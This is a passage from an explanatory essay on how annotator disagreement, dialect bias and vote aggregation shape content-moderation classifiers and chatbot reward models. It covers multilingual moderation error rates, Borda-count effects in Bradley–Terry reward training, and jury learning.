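The results probably understate what the best current models can do, since GPT-4o and the other models are old. WildGuard's developers also built it to screen chatbot conversations, not social media posts. The annotators could assume something about the author, while the models' basic prompt contained only a definition of the task.

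For other languages there is a broader test from October 2026. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, argue that moderation systems react to how a message looks instead of what it does. Two of the three work for a company that builds safety systems. For the dialect penalty in English they still rely on the 2019 studies, but they ran new tests of five open systems in eleven languages. Some test posts were harmless but resembled hate, such as a reply that quotes an insult in order to condemn it. Others were hateful but contained no slurs, swear words or explicit insults. These are results for the larger of two versions of Qwen3Guard, a model released in 2025:

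| Language | Harmless posts flagged | Hateful posts missed | Model's ranking score | Native-speaking annotators |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 26.2% | 8.6% | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| Spanish | 30.5% | 9.3% | 0.81 | 0.93 |
| Arabic | 28.7% | 63.4% | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 19.9% | 77.1% | 0.54 | 0.92 |

The ranking score is the probability that the model rates a random hateful post above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance. The annotators' figure is the average of their accuracy on hateful posts and their accuracy on harmless ones. Arabic speakers therefore lose about as many harmless posts as English speakers but get far less protection from hate. The larger version of the model scored higher than the smaller one in English (0.84 against 0.73) but no higher in Hindi, so it widened the gap between the two languages.

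Some gap between the best and worst language would appear by chance. Sabadin and colleagues calculate that if a system had a true error rate of 10 per cent in each of ten languages, tests of 100 posts per language would show an average gap of 9 points. The gap of 55 points between English and Arabic is much too large to be explained by chance. The scores are less certain, because Qwen3Guard's developers built it to judge requests to chatbots. Native-speaking annotators also labelled 55 per cent of the supposedly harmless French posts as hateful, so some of the ground truth is doubtful.

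### How standards reach a chatbot

A chatbot first learns standards from web text. *When to Invoke*, a 2026 paper on fairness in toxicity judgments, describes models trained on such text as more sensitive to mentions of minorities and less sensitive to indirect attacks on majority groups.

The developer's instructions tell annotators what counts as a good or harmful answer, and a small change in them can alter the standard. For Perspective, for example, Jigsaw publicly defined a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and also likely to make people leave a discussion. According to Hartmann and colleagues, its annotation scheme let annotators apply the label if either condition held. Annotators could therefore label a rude joke toxic even if it was unlikely to make anyone leave, although it would not meet the public definition.

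Researchers can also give instructions directly to the model. Chance and Chang added a statement that reclaimed language is not a violation to the policy used by ShieldGemma, a Google moderation model. Its average violation score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts and by 0.06 for derogatory ones. The change protected more of the reclaimed posts but risked missing more abuse.

Annotators who compare answers add their own standards through the reward model. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on pairs of answers in which one was known to be better, then tested them again after using software to rewrite the requests and answers in African American English. Accuracy fell by an average of 4 percentage points, and the fall was significant for 12 models. One model preferred a refusal when the request was "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" but preferred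 the answer "1234" when the request was "What my partner iPhone PIN?".

All 17 models also scored mainstream English higher than the answers machine-translated into African American English, but awkward translation may explain this. Speakers of the dialect rated the naturalness of one translation method at only 3 out of 5. On pairs of texts written by people, six models scored mainstream English higher, nine scored African American English higher, and two showed no significant difference. Mire and colleagues also note that little is known about who labels most of the data used to train reward models, so it is unclear how much of the loss in accuracy comes from the annotators' own views of the dialect.

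### Whose opinions chatbots give

Comparing a chatbot's answers with opinion polls shows the combined effect of web text, instructions and annotators, though not how much each contributed. In 2023, Santurkar and colleagues found that language models' opinions were closer to those of left-leaning, educated and wealthy people. The same year, Durmus and colleagues found that models' answers still differed from people's even when the models were asked to answer as people from a particular country. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (Nguyen and Ahmad, 2026) summarises both results. A 2024 study found that GPT models expressed Western European values by default. Telling the models which culture to represent brought their values closer to those of its people in more than 70 per cent of countries, according to *Measuring the Machine* (2026).

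Those models are long out of date, but newer ones lean in a similar direction. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, put 47 survey questions to ten models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4. They compared the models' most common answers with those of 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel. For a person *p*, a model *m* and a question with *R* possible answers, the score is

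A = 1 − |aₚ − aₘ| / R

where aₚ and aₘ are the positions of the two answers on the scale. If a person chooses 2 on a six-point scale and the model chooses 5, the score is 1 − 3/6 = 0.5. The models were closer to richer and more educated people and to people in more Western countries. A person's country alone explained about as much of the variation in scores as 15 social characteristics together, including education, income and religion.

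Average scores ranged from 0.58 for GPT-5.5 to 0.75 for Claude Opus 4.7, but Claude does not necessarily represent Europeans better, because the formula favors middling answers. A model that always chose 3 on a six-point scale could never score below 0.5, while one that always chose 1 could score as low as 0.17.

Nguyen and Ahmad give another reason to distrust rankings of models. They put ten questions about values to twelve mostly small or older models and calculated

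noise-to-signal ratio = (σ₁ + σ₂) / σ₃

where σ₁ is the spread of a model's answers when the same prompt is repeated, σ₂ is the spread across 30 rewordings, and σ₃ is the spread between different models' average answers. A ratio above 1 means that the noise in a model's answers exceeds the typical difference between models. This happened in 49 of 117 cases. Changing the tone of the prompt could move a model as far across a map of cultural values as the distance between some countries. Even so, every model that the researchers could place fell in the half of the map associated with self-expression, which fits the earlier finding of a Western lean. Two models refused too many questions to be placed at all.

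Chatbots' answers also vary less than people's. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) reports that when models were asked to answer as a "typical person", their answers fell in the Catholic European part of the same map and varied much less than those of real respondents. In *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (2025), Galarnyk, Shah and colleagues asked 11 models how many people would agree with everyday moral rules and compared their answers with those of 100 Americans. Every model's answers were closest to those of an age group under 40, and eight of the 11 models' answers were closest to those of people earning $75,000 to $100,000. The models agreed with one another more than the people did, but agreement was low in both groups.

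Recent results conflict on whether a model can stand in for annotators from a particular group, as some developers want. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026), six models, including GPT-6-sol, answered survey questions as 640 invented people. No model got the direction of the difference between groups right in more than 51 of 110 comparisons. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) found that replacing a person's entire stated identity barely changed a model's answers, and that characteristics based on race had the weakest effect.

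*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) is more encouraging. Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 correctly predicted the direction of 79 to 83 per cent of 382 differences between groups, counting an answer equal to the national figure as half right. A simple statistical model based on demographics scored 77 per cent. The results may conflict because the tasks differed. Claude gave percentages for groups, while the invented people each had to choose an answer. If so, a developer who wants to know how older women would label a comment should ask the model what share of them would call it offensive, rather than tell it to pretend to be an older woman.

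### When one model labels data for the next

When a model's labels are used to train other models, its standards can spread well beyond its own users. Suppose an older model wrongly flags 25 per cent of harmless posts in African American English and 5 per cent of other harmless posts. A developer trains a new model on its labels, which the new model learns to reproduce exactly. If the developer also uses the old model's labels to test the new one, the new model will score 100 per cent. Only a comparison with labels from another source would reveal the difference in error rates between the dialects.

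Hartmann and colleagues describe researchers using Perspective to label data, to remove toxic text before training language models, and to grade the models afterwards. Among the papers they reviewed, 29 used it to filter training text and 61 to evaluate language models. Perspective's engineering manager told Tech Brew that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic used it to check their models' output and reduce harmful training data (*How Google's forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer*, 2023).

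Filtering changes what a language model gets to read. Suppose 10 per cent of a collection is in African American English, and a filter removes 39 per cent of those texts and 19 per cent of the rest. These are roughly the rates at which one of the 2019 models predicted "offensive" for tweets in each dialect. The dialect's share of what remains is

(0.10 × 0.61) / (0.10 × 0.61 + 0.90 × 0.81) ≈ 7.7 per cent

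The new model would be trained on less of the dialect, especially its informal use, and might therefore interpret it less well. A developer who graded the model with the same filter would see no sign of this problem.

Changes to a shared model also affect the work that depends on it. Jigsaw retrained Perspective without numbering the versions. When researchers rescored a standard set of prompts with a later version, about 10,000 moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way. The new scores changed the ranking of 37 language models on a toxicity benchmark, although none of those models had changed.

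Translation can carry annotators' standards from one language to another. Sabadin and colleagues say that recent multilingual safety models learn largely from machine-translated English safety data. An American annotator's judgment of an English sentence can therefore become the label for its Arabic translation, without an Arabic speaker deciding whether it fits.

Models can also help correct labels. In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021) used GPT-3 to translate tweets labelled toxic from African American English into white-aligned English. If a toxicity model classified the translation as non-toxic, they changed the original tweet's label to non-toxic. Training on the corrected labels reduced dialect bias more than methods for removing it from a model trained on the old labels. But the method depends on the toxicity model classifying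 white-aligned English correctly, so any mistakes it makes there carry over into the new labels.

### Whether prejudice belongs in the labels

Differences between annotators can carry information, but a developer need not preserve all of them. Some are mistakes. Zhou and colleagues found many annotation errors in the larger of the two Twitter collections, and suggest that annotators may have judged one tweet by a single vulgar word. Other differences reflect prejudice. One post in the study of attitudes read, "I don't like black doctors, it's just my preference". An annotator may read it carefully and sincerely label it inoffensive, but many people would not want a moderation model to learn from that label.

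Critics reply that excluding such labels is also a value choice, because someone has to decide which views count as prejudice. Sap and colleagues report that some teams have selected crowdworkers for their liberal views. If a model trained on those workers' labels removes a conservative's post, he could reasonably ask why people like him had no say in the labels.

The reply is correct, but it does not make every exclusion arbitrary. A medical forum that bans racial discrimination can reject the label on the post about doctors by pointing to its rule, and can explain this to the annotator and its members. It would have a weaker case for rejecting everyone who finds the question about white history month tactless but not racist, because people who support the rule could disagree about that post. Including every label is also a value choice, because the target then depends on how many prejudiced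 people happened to sign up.

Excluding people for their opinions can also fail to address the problem, as the activists' dataset shows. For dialect, Sap and colleagues suggest including annotators who speak African American English or understand that its typical words are not inherently toxic. They also want dataset builders to report annotators' attitudes and backgrounds, which would let later users see whose standards the labels reflect before training a model on them.

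## What is lost when many judgments become one answer

Recruiting annotators who speak African American English will improve a model only if their answers affect the labels it learns from. Developers usually collect several answers to each comment and keep the majority answer as the label, so a group can judge every comment and still have no effect on the labels.

Suppose 100 annotators read the same comment, 70 from group A and 30 from group B. In group A 20 per cent find it offensive, and in group B 80 per cent do:

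| | Offensive | Not offensive | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Group A | 14 | 56 | 70 |
| Group B | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| Total | 38 | 62 | 100 |

The majority label, "not offensive", matches the views of 62 people, 56 in group A and only 6 in group B. If the developer had recruited 40 people from A and 60 from B, 56 of them (8 from A and 48 from B) would have voted "offensive", and the label would have flipped without anyone changing their mind. At these rates, the label flips once B makes up more than half of the annotators.

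The label also depends on chance, because few datasets have 100 annotators per comment. If a developer draws five people at random from a large pool with the original mix, there is about a 28 per cent chance that at least three of them will call the comment offensive.

A vote of 62 to 38 produces the same label as a vote of 99 to 1, so a model trained on majority labels can't learn how many people objected or who they were. Keeping the label distribution would preserve the 38 per cent, but not the fact that most of the objectors belong to group B, which supplied 30 per cent of the answers. If the two groups split this way on a thousand comments, B loses every vote, and the majority labels are the same as if it had supplied no answers.

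Annotators often disagree. Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, cite a collection of 24,000 tweets in which 5 per cent were marked as hate speech by a majority of their annotators but only 1.3 per cent by all of them, so about three in four of the majority-labelled tweets had at least one dissenter. In a survey reported in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), 85 per cent of comments drew some disagreement, although this included disagreement about whether people were comfortable seeing the comment anywhere online.

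### The ceiling on agreement

If a share *p* of people answer yes to an item, a model that outputs "yes" matches *p* of them and a model that outputs "no" matches 1 − *p*. No single answer can match more than the larger of the two. Averaging over *n* items gives a ceiling on any model's agreement with individuals:

ceiling = (1/n) Σ max(pᵢ, 1 − pᵢ)

Suppose 38 per cent of people find one comment offensive, 5 per cent a second and 47 per cent a third. The best single answer for each is "not offensive", which matches 62, 95 and 53 per cent of people, or 70 per cent on average. These answers would score 100 per cent against the majority labels. A larger model would not raise the 70 per cent, because no model can do better while everyone gets the same answer.

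Varying the answer at random doesn't help. A model that called the first comment offensive 38 per cent of the time, in proportion to the votes, would match a randomly chosen person 0.38² + 0.62² = 53 per cent of the time, compared with 62 per cent if it always gave the majority answer.

The ceiling is hard to measure because nobody knows the true value of *p*. Careless errors make it look too low. If everyone considers a comment harmless but one person in ten clicks the wrong button, the measured ceiling is 90 per cent when it should be 100. Using few annotators makes it look too high. When a population is evenly split, the true ceiling is 50 per cent, but five annotators can't split evenly, and their majority will average 69 per cent.

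### Separating disagreement from inconsistency

Gordon and colleagues dealt with careless errors by using cases in which the same person had labelled the same comment twice. They define an annotator's primary label as the one that person would give most often if they could label an item again and again, attentively and with no memory of earlier answers. Let *f* be the chance that any one answer departs from the primary label. On a yes-or-no question, two answers by the same person differ when exactly one of them is a departure, so the rate of self-contradiction is

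r = 2f(1 − f), which gives f = [1 − √(1 − 2r)] / 2

They applied this to a public dataset from Jigsaw, the maker of Perspective, with 1.8 million comments and about 100,000 repeated labels. Few people had labelled any particular comment more than once, so the researchers grouped comments by how divided the annotators were and estimated *f* for each group. Among comments that 55 to 60 per cent of annotators had marked as toxic, people contradicted themselves 29.1 per cent of the time, which makes *f* about 0.18.

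They could then estimate how people's primary labels would split. If a share *q* of annotators have "toxic" as their primary label, the observed share is p = (1 − f)q + f(1 − q). Solving for *q* gives

q = (p − f) / (1 − 2f)

For a comment with six "toxic" labels out of ten, *q* is about 0.65. The annotators' inconsistency had made them look more evenly divided than they were, but roughly a third disagreed with the majority even after correcting for it.

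Finally, the researchers drew ten labels per comment from the corrected split and scored a classifier's output against all ten. Their main measure was ROC AUC, a ranking score that Sabadin and colleagues also used for Qwen3Guard. It is the area under the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve, which plots the share of toxic comments a classifier catches against the share of harmless ones it flags, at every threshold for removal. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

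The best published model for the Jigsaw task had a ROC AUC of 0.95 against majority labels. Gordon and colleagues compared it with an "oracle", an imaginary classifier that always outputs the majority label. The oracle scores 1.0 against majority labels but 0.73 against the corrected individual labels. The 0.95 and 0.73 belong to different classifiers, although Stanford HAI's *Why AI Struggles To Recognize Toxic Speech on Social Media* (2021) presents 0.73 as the real score of models that had seemed to reach 0.95. When Gordon and colleagues tested one real classifier both ways, its score fell from 0.973 to 0.726.

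The oracle's recall, the share of individual "toxic" judgments that it catches, was 0.49. So about half of those judgments were about comments that the majority considered acceptable.

The losses were much smaller on tasks with clearer answers. These are the oracle's accuracies on four other datasets:

| Task | Scored against all individual labels | After correcting for inconsistency |
| --- | --- | --- |
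| Choosing the meaning of a word in a sentence | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| Naming the object in a photograph | 90.1% | 91.1% |
| Rating adult content on web pages | 79.1% | 79.5% |
| Judging whether a news article is credible | 49.1% | 62.6% |

The figure for credibility is the least certain, because it comes from only 50 articles and no annotator had labelled any of them twice. The researchers instead fitted a statistical model of each annotator's habits and counted the labels it failed to predict as inconsistency. On adult content, where they could compare the two methods, the model gave an *f* of 0.23 and repeated labels gave 0.05. The model-based method can evidently count a good deal of real disagreement as inconsistency.

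### How firm the 0.73 is

On the toxicity data, the method used for credibility gives 0.81, and no correction gives 0.70. Gordon and colleagues also checked their correction on 577 comments that at least one person had labelled three or more times. It closed 36 per cent of the gap between the ROC AUC from single labels and the ROC AUC from each person's most frequent label. The correction therefore moves the score in the right direction, but it probably still counts some of each person's inconsistency as disagreement between people, which would make 0.73 too low.

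They describe the oracle's results as the best any classifier could achieve. This is true of accuracy but not of ROC AUC. The oracle gives the same score to a comment that nobody finds toxic and to one that 40 per cent find toxic. A model that scored comments by the share of people who object would give the second comment a higher score, so its ROC AUC could exceed 0.73. It would lose this advantage once a platform had to decide which comments to remove.

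The classifiers in the study predate current language models, and no one seems to have published a repeat of the test on newer ones. Better models would not raise the oracle's score, though, because the oracle already predicts the majority perfectly. Its score would change only if the annotators, the comments or the instructions changed.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), the closest later work, examines the annotators in two datasets of people's judgments about chatbots. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6 per cent of prompts and moved average ratings by 13 points on a 100-point scale. The inconsistent answers leaned in a particular direction, which conflicts with the assumption in Gordon's correction that slips are equally likely either way.

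Removing annotators is less precise than correcting their labels because it also changes who votes. If inconsistent annotators were more common in group B, removing them would move the majority label towards group A's view. Some of the 18.6 per cent may reflect shifts like this.

Automatic classifiers also disagree with each other. *Navigating the Sea of LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared four that researchers use to grade language models' output. Kappa was below 0.20 for most pairs, and the highest was only 0.38. Lopsided labels may have lowered some of these figures, but a developer could still get a different verdict by choosing a different classifier.

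### How reward models merge comparisons

Reward models also merge many people's judgments, although nobody counts the votes openly. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the most common way to train one still uses the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each answer a score *u* and assumes that the probability of an annotator preferring answer *a* to answer *b* is

P(a over b) = exp(u(a)) / [exp(u(a)) + exp(u(b))]

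Two options with equal scores each have a 50 per cent chance of being chosen, and an option that leads by one point has a 73 per cent chance. Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible.

If 62 of 100 annotators prefer *a*, its fitted score is higher than the alternative's by ln(62/38), or about 0.49. The gap would be the same if all 100 were unsure and each chose *a* 62 per cent of the time. The scores therefore don't show whether annotators disagree with one another or are each unsure, a distinction that Gordon and colleagues tried to recover.

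The lead reflects the size of the minority, but training the chatbot can erase this information. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give the standard formula, in which training multiplies the odds of *a* against *b* by exp(β × lead). β sets how strongly training favours high scores over staying close to the original model. If the chatbot originally gave both answers equally often, then with β = 1 it ends up giving *a* 62 per cent of the time. With β = 10 it gives *a* more than 99 per cent of the time, so users almost never see the answer that 38 people preferred.

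With three or more answers, the reward model may not follow the majority. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that pooled comparisons rank answers by their Borda count, in which each voter gives an answer one point for every rival they rank below it. The proof uses the fact that, under the best-fitting scores, each answer's predicted win rates against its rivals add up to the same total as its actual win rates. Raising an answer's score raises its predicted wins, so an answer with more actual wins must have a higher score.

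Suppose 55 people rank three answers X, Y, Z, from best to worst, and 45 rank them Y, Z, X. A majority of 55 prefers X to Y, and the same majority prefers X to Z. But the Borda counts are:

- X: 55 × 2 = 110
- Y: 55 × 1 + 45 × 2 = 145
- Z: 45 × 1 = 45

So Y gets the highest reward. Fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to these rankings shows where the majority's preference goes:

| Comparison | People who prefer the first answer | Prediction from the best-fitting scores |
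| --- | --- | --- |
| X against Y | 55% | 37% |
| X against Z | 55% | 73% |
| Y against Z | 100% | 82% |

The fitted scores match each answer's total, since 37 + 73 is 110, but they reverse the preference between X and Y. Three scores on a single scale can't reproduce all three percentages, so the fit spreads the error across them.

Y's win also depends on Z being among the candidates. With only X and Y, X would win by 55 to 45. Everyone thinks Z is worse than Y, yet adding it changes the winner. Z could be a clumsier paraphrase of Y. Halpern and colleagues point out that language models produce many near-copies of the same answer, so a reward can depend on how many slightly different versions of an answer a model happened to produce. They describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers with many near-copies, though someone must decide how similar two answers must be to count as copies.

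Annotators could also exploit the rule. If the 55 people who favour X falsely ranked Z above Y, the counts would become 110 for X, 100 for Z and 90 for Y, and X would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn about this incentive to misreport. Paid annotators who see one pair at a time would struggle to do this, but an organised group sending feedback through a public chatbot might manage it.

### How far the Borda result applies

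The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, an equal chance of drawing every pair, and a score for each answer that can change independently of the others. Real reward models have to score answers that were not in their training data, so changing one score changes others. Halpern and colleagues report proofs that such a model can rank an answer above one that every annotator prefers, which a Borda count never does. The proofs do not establish how often this happens.

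Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, report a more reassuring result. If developers take a majority vote on each pair before training, the reward model gives its highest score to any answer that beats every rival, which in the example is X. Halpern and colleagues say many prominent developers take such votes. But this discards the margins, so the 55-to-45 preference for X over Y counts as much as the unanimous preference for Y over Z.

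Xiao and colleagues' result also covers the common case in which only one annotator labels each pair. The guarantee is weaker than it sounds in this case, because the "majority" on each pair is one person. If 55 per cent of people prefer X to Y, 55 per cent prefer X to Z, and a different randomly chosen person judges each pair, the chance that X wins both is 0.55², or about 30 per cent.

Sometimes no answer wins a majority against each of the others. Suppose a third of people rank three answers X > Y > Z, a third rank them Y > Z > X, and a third rank them Z > X > Y. Two-thirds then prefer X to Y, two-thirds prefer Y to Z, and two-thirds prefer Z to X. Each answer has the same Borda count, so a Bradley–Terry model gives all three equal scores and predicts an even split on every pair, although two-thirds of people agree on each pair.

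Y can still be a reasonable choice in the earlier example, because everyone ranks it first or second, while 45 people rank X last. A company with one chatbot for all its users might well prefer the answer that nobody strongly dislikes. Halpern and colleagues note the usual objection that a Borda count favours bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate. Developers should choose between these rules deliberately, but at present the rule used can depend on a detail such as whether someone took a vote on each pair before training.

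### What comparisons leave out

Neither rule accounts for how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises American students on applying to college. Most of the users who give feedback are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for students from low-income families. Suppose 80 per cent of users find the information a small nuisance and lose 1 from it, while the other 20 per cent gain 10. Including it gives an average gain of 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, but users would vote against it by four to one.

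Comparisons record which answer each annotator prefers but not by how much, so collecting more of them would not show which answer does more good overall. Siththaranjan and colleagues give a case in which half of the annotators prefer answer *b* to answer *a* and half prefer *a*. If *b* is better by 3 for its supporters and worse by 1 for the rest, it is better on average. If it is better by 1 for its supporters and worse by 3 for the rest, it is worse on average. The comparisons are identical in both cases, so no method that uses only comparisons can distinguish them.

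Developers could ask people how strongly they feel, though people might exaggerate or interpret the rating scale differently. Giving more weight to strong feelings would also cater to whichever group has the most extreme preferences, which Siththaranjan and colleagues acknowledge could be dangerous.

### When one answer is needed

When annotators share a view, a vote removes most of their slips. Ghafouri and colleagues doubt that many annotations reflect real preferences, but they accept that merging labels recovers the right answer when the question is clear, people's views are stable and the task measures those views properly. Choosing the meaning of a word comes close to meeting these conditions, as the oracle's 99.7 per cent shows.

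Some questions also need a single decision even when people disagree. A forum can't both delete a comment and leave it up for everyone, and Gordon and colleagues give the similar example of YouTube deciding whether a video may earn advertising money. A single rule lets members know in advance what the forum allows, and it treats people alike when they post the same words. If every complaint counts equally, following the majority leaves the fewest people dissatisfied. In the example, keeping the comment leaves 38 people dissatisfied, while removing it would leave 62.

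But complaints may not count equally. If the comment insults group B, the 38 people who find it offensive may have more at stake than the 62 who don't. Removing it is the better choice if leaving it up is more than about 1.6 times (62/38) as bad for each person who objects as removing it is for each person who doesn't. Gordon and colleagues admit that their measure gives everyone one vote, which puts minorities at a disadvantage.

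The need for one decision is therefore a weak reason to keep only one label. The forum can store all 100 answers and merge them when it knows what the decision is for. Because 38 per cent found the comment offensive, it might hide the comment from a page for children and leave it up elsewhere. It might give some annotators more say, as a method called jury learning allows, or weight the answers by principles that its members have voted on. If it had stored only "not offensive", it would have to pay 100 people to judge the comment again.

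## Models that keep judgments apart, and separate standards for groups

A forum that stores all 100 answers still has to handle new comments that nobody has judged. It can train a model on the separate answers, so that the model predicts the disagreement as well as the winning side. Researchers have three main designs for this. For the comment that 20 per cent of group A and 80 per cent of group B found offensive, they would work like this:

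| Design | Input | What the model learns to match | Ideal output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Label distribution | The comment | The share of people who gave each answer | 38% "offensive" |
| Annotator-level model | The comment and one annotator | That annotator's answer | A separate answer for each of the 100 |
| Clustering | The comment and a cluster of annotators who tend to agree | The cluster's majority label | "Not offensive" for one cluster, "offensive" for another |

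### Predicting the distribution

To train a model to predict a distribution, engineers use the observed shares instead of a single label. Cross-entropy is then lowest when the model's output equals the share of annotators who chose "offensive". Averaged over the 100 annotators, and using natural logarithms, an output of 0.38, the observed share, has an error of 0.66, and an output of 0.05 has an error of 1.17. If the engineers keep only the majority label, the errors are 0.48 and 0.05 respectively, so training pushes the model towards near-certainty that the comment is harmless.

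Since 2021, a series of competitions called Learning With Disagreements has tested models like this. The report on the second edition, *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (2023), calls training on merged labels "obviously inappropriate" for subjective tasks. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes the third, in which 15 teams submitted predictions. The organisers stopped using cross-entropy to score distributions, partly because the score for a perfect prediction depends on how much the annotators disagree. For example, a perfect prediction gets 0 for a comment on which everyone agrees but 0.66 for the forum's comment.

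For yes-or-no labels, they used the Manhattan distance, which adds up the differences between the predicted and observed shares. For ratings, they used the Wasserstein distance, which also takes into account how far apart the ratings are. In one test item, Steve says "hi!" and the other person replies "hi". Four annotators rated the sarcasm of the reply 1, 1, 2 and 3 on a six-point scale. If a model predicts that everyone will answer 1, matching the actual ratings means moving a quarter of the predicted answers by one point and a quarter by two, a distance of 0.75. If it predicts that everyone will answer 6, the distance is 4.25.

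The hardest dataset contained 18,778 exchanges from Twitter and Reddit in nine languages, which 506 annotators marked as ironic or not. The best team's average distance was 0.422, so its predicted share of "ironic" answers was off by about 21 percentage points. Always predicting the most common distribution was off by about 26 points. Much of the best team's error may be unavoidable, because an exchange had only about five annotators on average. If 30 per cent of a population would call a reply ironic, the share among five randomly chosen people will differ from that by an average of about 17 points.

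### Predicting each annotator

A distribution shows how many people object but not who they are. Annotator-level models keep that information. In a common version, a shared language model converts the comment into a list of numbers, and a separate output layer for each annotator turns the list into that person's predicted answer. Training minimises

L = −Σ log P(yᵢⱼ | xⱼ, i)

where xⱼ is comment *j* and yᵢⱼ is annotator *i*'s answer to it. The sum covers only the answers that exist. Someone who labelled 20 comments trains their own layer on 20 examples, while the shared part learns from everyone. Engineers can also write an identifying number for the annotator into the input, or show a large language model some of the annotator's past answers.

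The three leading teams in 2025 averaged the predicted answers to get a distribution. On irony, the best team still got 28.9 per cent of individual answers wrong, compared with 31.6 per cent for always giving the most common answer. No other team did significantly better than that rule.

The gains were larger on two small datasets in which the same four annotators had labelled everything. In the task of judging what follows from a sentence, the best error rate was 12.4 per cent, compared with 34.5 per cent for the simple rule. The leading models there also used the annotators' written explanations of their labels, which a forum would rarely have. All the annotators in the tests had also supplied training data, so the competition does not show how well the models would predict a new annotator's labels.

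### Grouping people by their answers

Some annotators label too few items to train a model of their own. In one collection of posts in Nigerian Pidgin, one person labelled 7,982 and another only 676. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Belay, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) therefore groups annotators who answer alike. It computes Cohen's kappa for each pair of annotators on the items both labelled, and treats 1 − κ as the distance between them. A standard algorithm then sorts the annotators into clusters, usually three. Each cluster votes on every item its members labelled, and a model learns the clusters' separate answers.

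Clustering people by their answers requires no information about their age, race or politics. If groups A and B consistently answered differently, the algorithm could find them even if nobody had defined the groups in advance, and it would put a member of A who usually agreed with B in B's cluster.

The researchers tested their methods on 40 datasets in 18 languages, though only 15 had enough annotators to need clustering. On those 15, they compared models trained for each cluster of annotators with models trained for each annotator, using macro-F1, a score that balances missed cases against false alarms and gives every label equal weight. The cluster models scored higher on 11 of the 15 datasets. They also scored higher than a model trained on majority labels on 11 of the 15.

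Belay and colleagues put the clusters' predictions to a vote and scored the winner against the majority label. The results show that clustering can help predict the majority, but they don't measure how well the models preserve minority views, because a cluster that was outvoted every time would add nothing to the score even if the model predicted its answers perfectly. The vote also gave every cluster equal weight. In the Nigerian Pidgin data, a cluster with 1,266 labels counted as much as one with 9,736, so a small group's influence depended on where the algorithm drew the boundaries.

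### Jury learning

Someone who has a prediction for every annotator can choose whose predictions should count. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, built a system for doing this with a public dataset of 107,620 comments. Each comment had toxicity ratings from five people, on a scale from 0 to 4, and the 17,280 annotators had also answered questions about themselves. The system works in four steps:

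1. It learns to predict each annotator's rating from the comment's text, the annotator's identity and the groups the annotator belongs to. The design comes from recommender systems, which predict how a particular viewer will rate a film.
2. The user describes who should fill the seats on a jury, such as six conservatives and six liberals. Who should have the power to make this choice is a separate question.
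3. The program draws 100 juries at random from the annotators who fit the description, and predicts every juror's rating.
4. It averages the ratings within each jury and takes the median of the 100 averages.

Taking the median in the last step limits the influence of one unusual jury. If there were only five juries, with averages of 0.8, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 3.6, the mean would be 1.6 but the median would be 1.2. The median does not correct the error if the model misjudges most jurors in the same direction.

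The program can also search for the smallest change in a jury's membership that would reverse its verdict. In the forum's example, juries with eight members from A and four from B would on average cast 40 per cent of their votes for "offensive". With five from A and seven from B, the average would be 55 per cent, so replacing three jurors would usually change the outcome.

Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries for a fictional platform. They analysed 16 of the juries, because two moderators had misunderstood an option on the form. The share of people who were not white was 2.9 times as large on the juries as among the dataset's annotators. The juries' decisions about whether a comment was toxic differed from a standard classifier's in an average of 13.6 per cent of cases. When predicting individual jurors' ratings, the system was off by an average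 of 0.62 points, compared with 1.05 for the standard classifier.

The smaller error is good evidence that the system represents the chosen jurors better. The 14 per cent is harder to interpret because there is no independent check on which of the changed decisions were improvements. The system differed from the standard classifier in design as well as in whose ratings it used, so some decisions might have changed even with a jury that matched the dataset's mix of annotators.

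On the full test set, the standard classifier's average error was 1.12 for Black annotators and 0.83 for Asian annotators. Jury learning lowered these errors to 0.65 and 0.62, which removed most of the difference between the groups.

### When separate answers help

Jury learning still produces one verdict per comment. If the forum can show different things to different people, it could hide the comment from group B and leave it visible to group A. The single verdict matches the views of 62 people, while separate verdicts match the views of 80 (56 in A and 24 in B). The other 20 disagree with the majority of their own group.

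The gain is this large only because the groups' majorities are on opposite sides. If 35 per cent of A and 45 per cent of B had found the comment offensive, the overall share would still be 38 per cent (0.7 × 35 + 0.3 × 45). But "not offensive" would be the best answer for both groups, so separate answers would match 62 people, the same number as a single answer. Studies often report that two groups' average ratings differ significantly, but this does not by itself show that the groups need different decisions.

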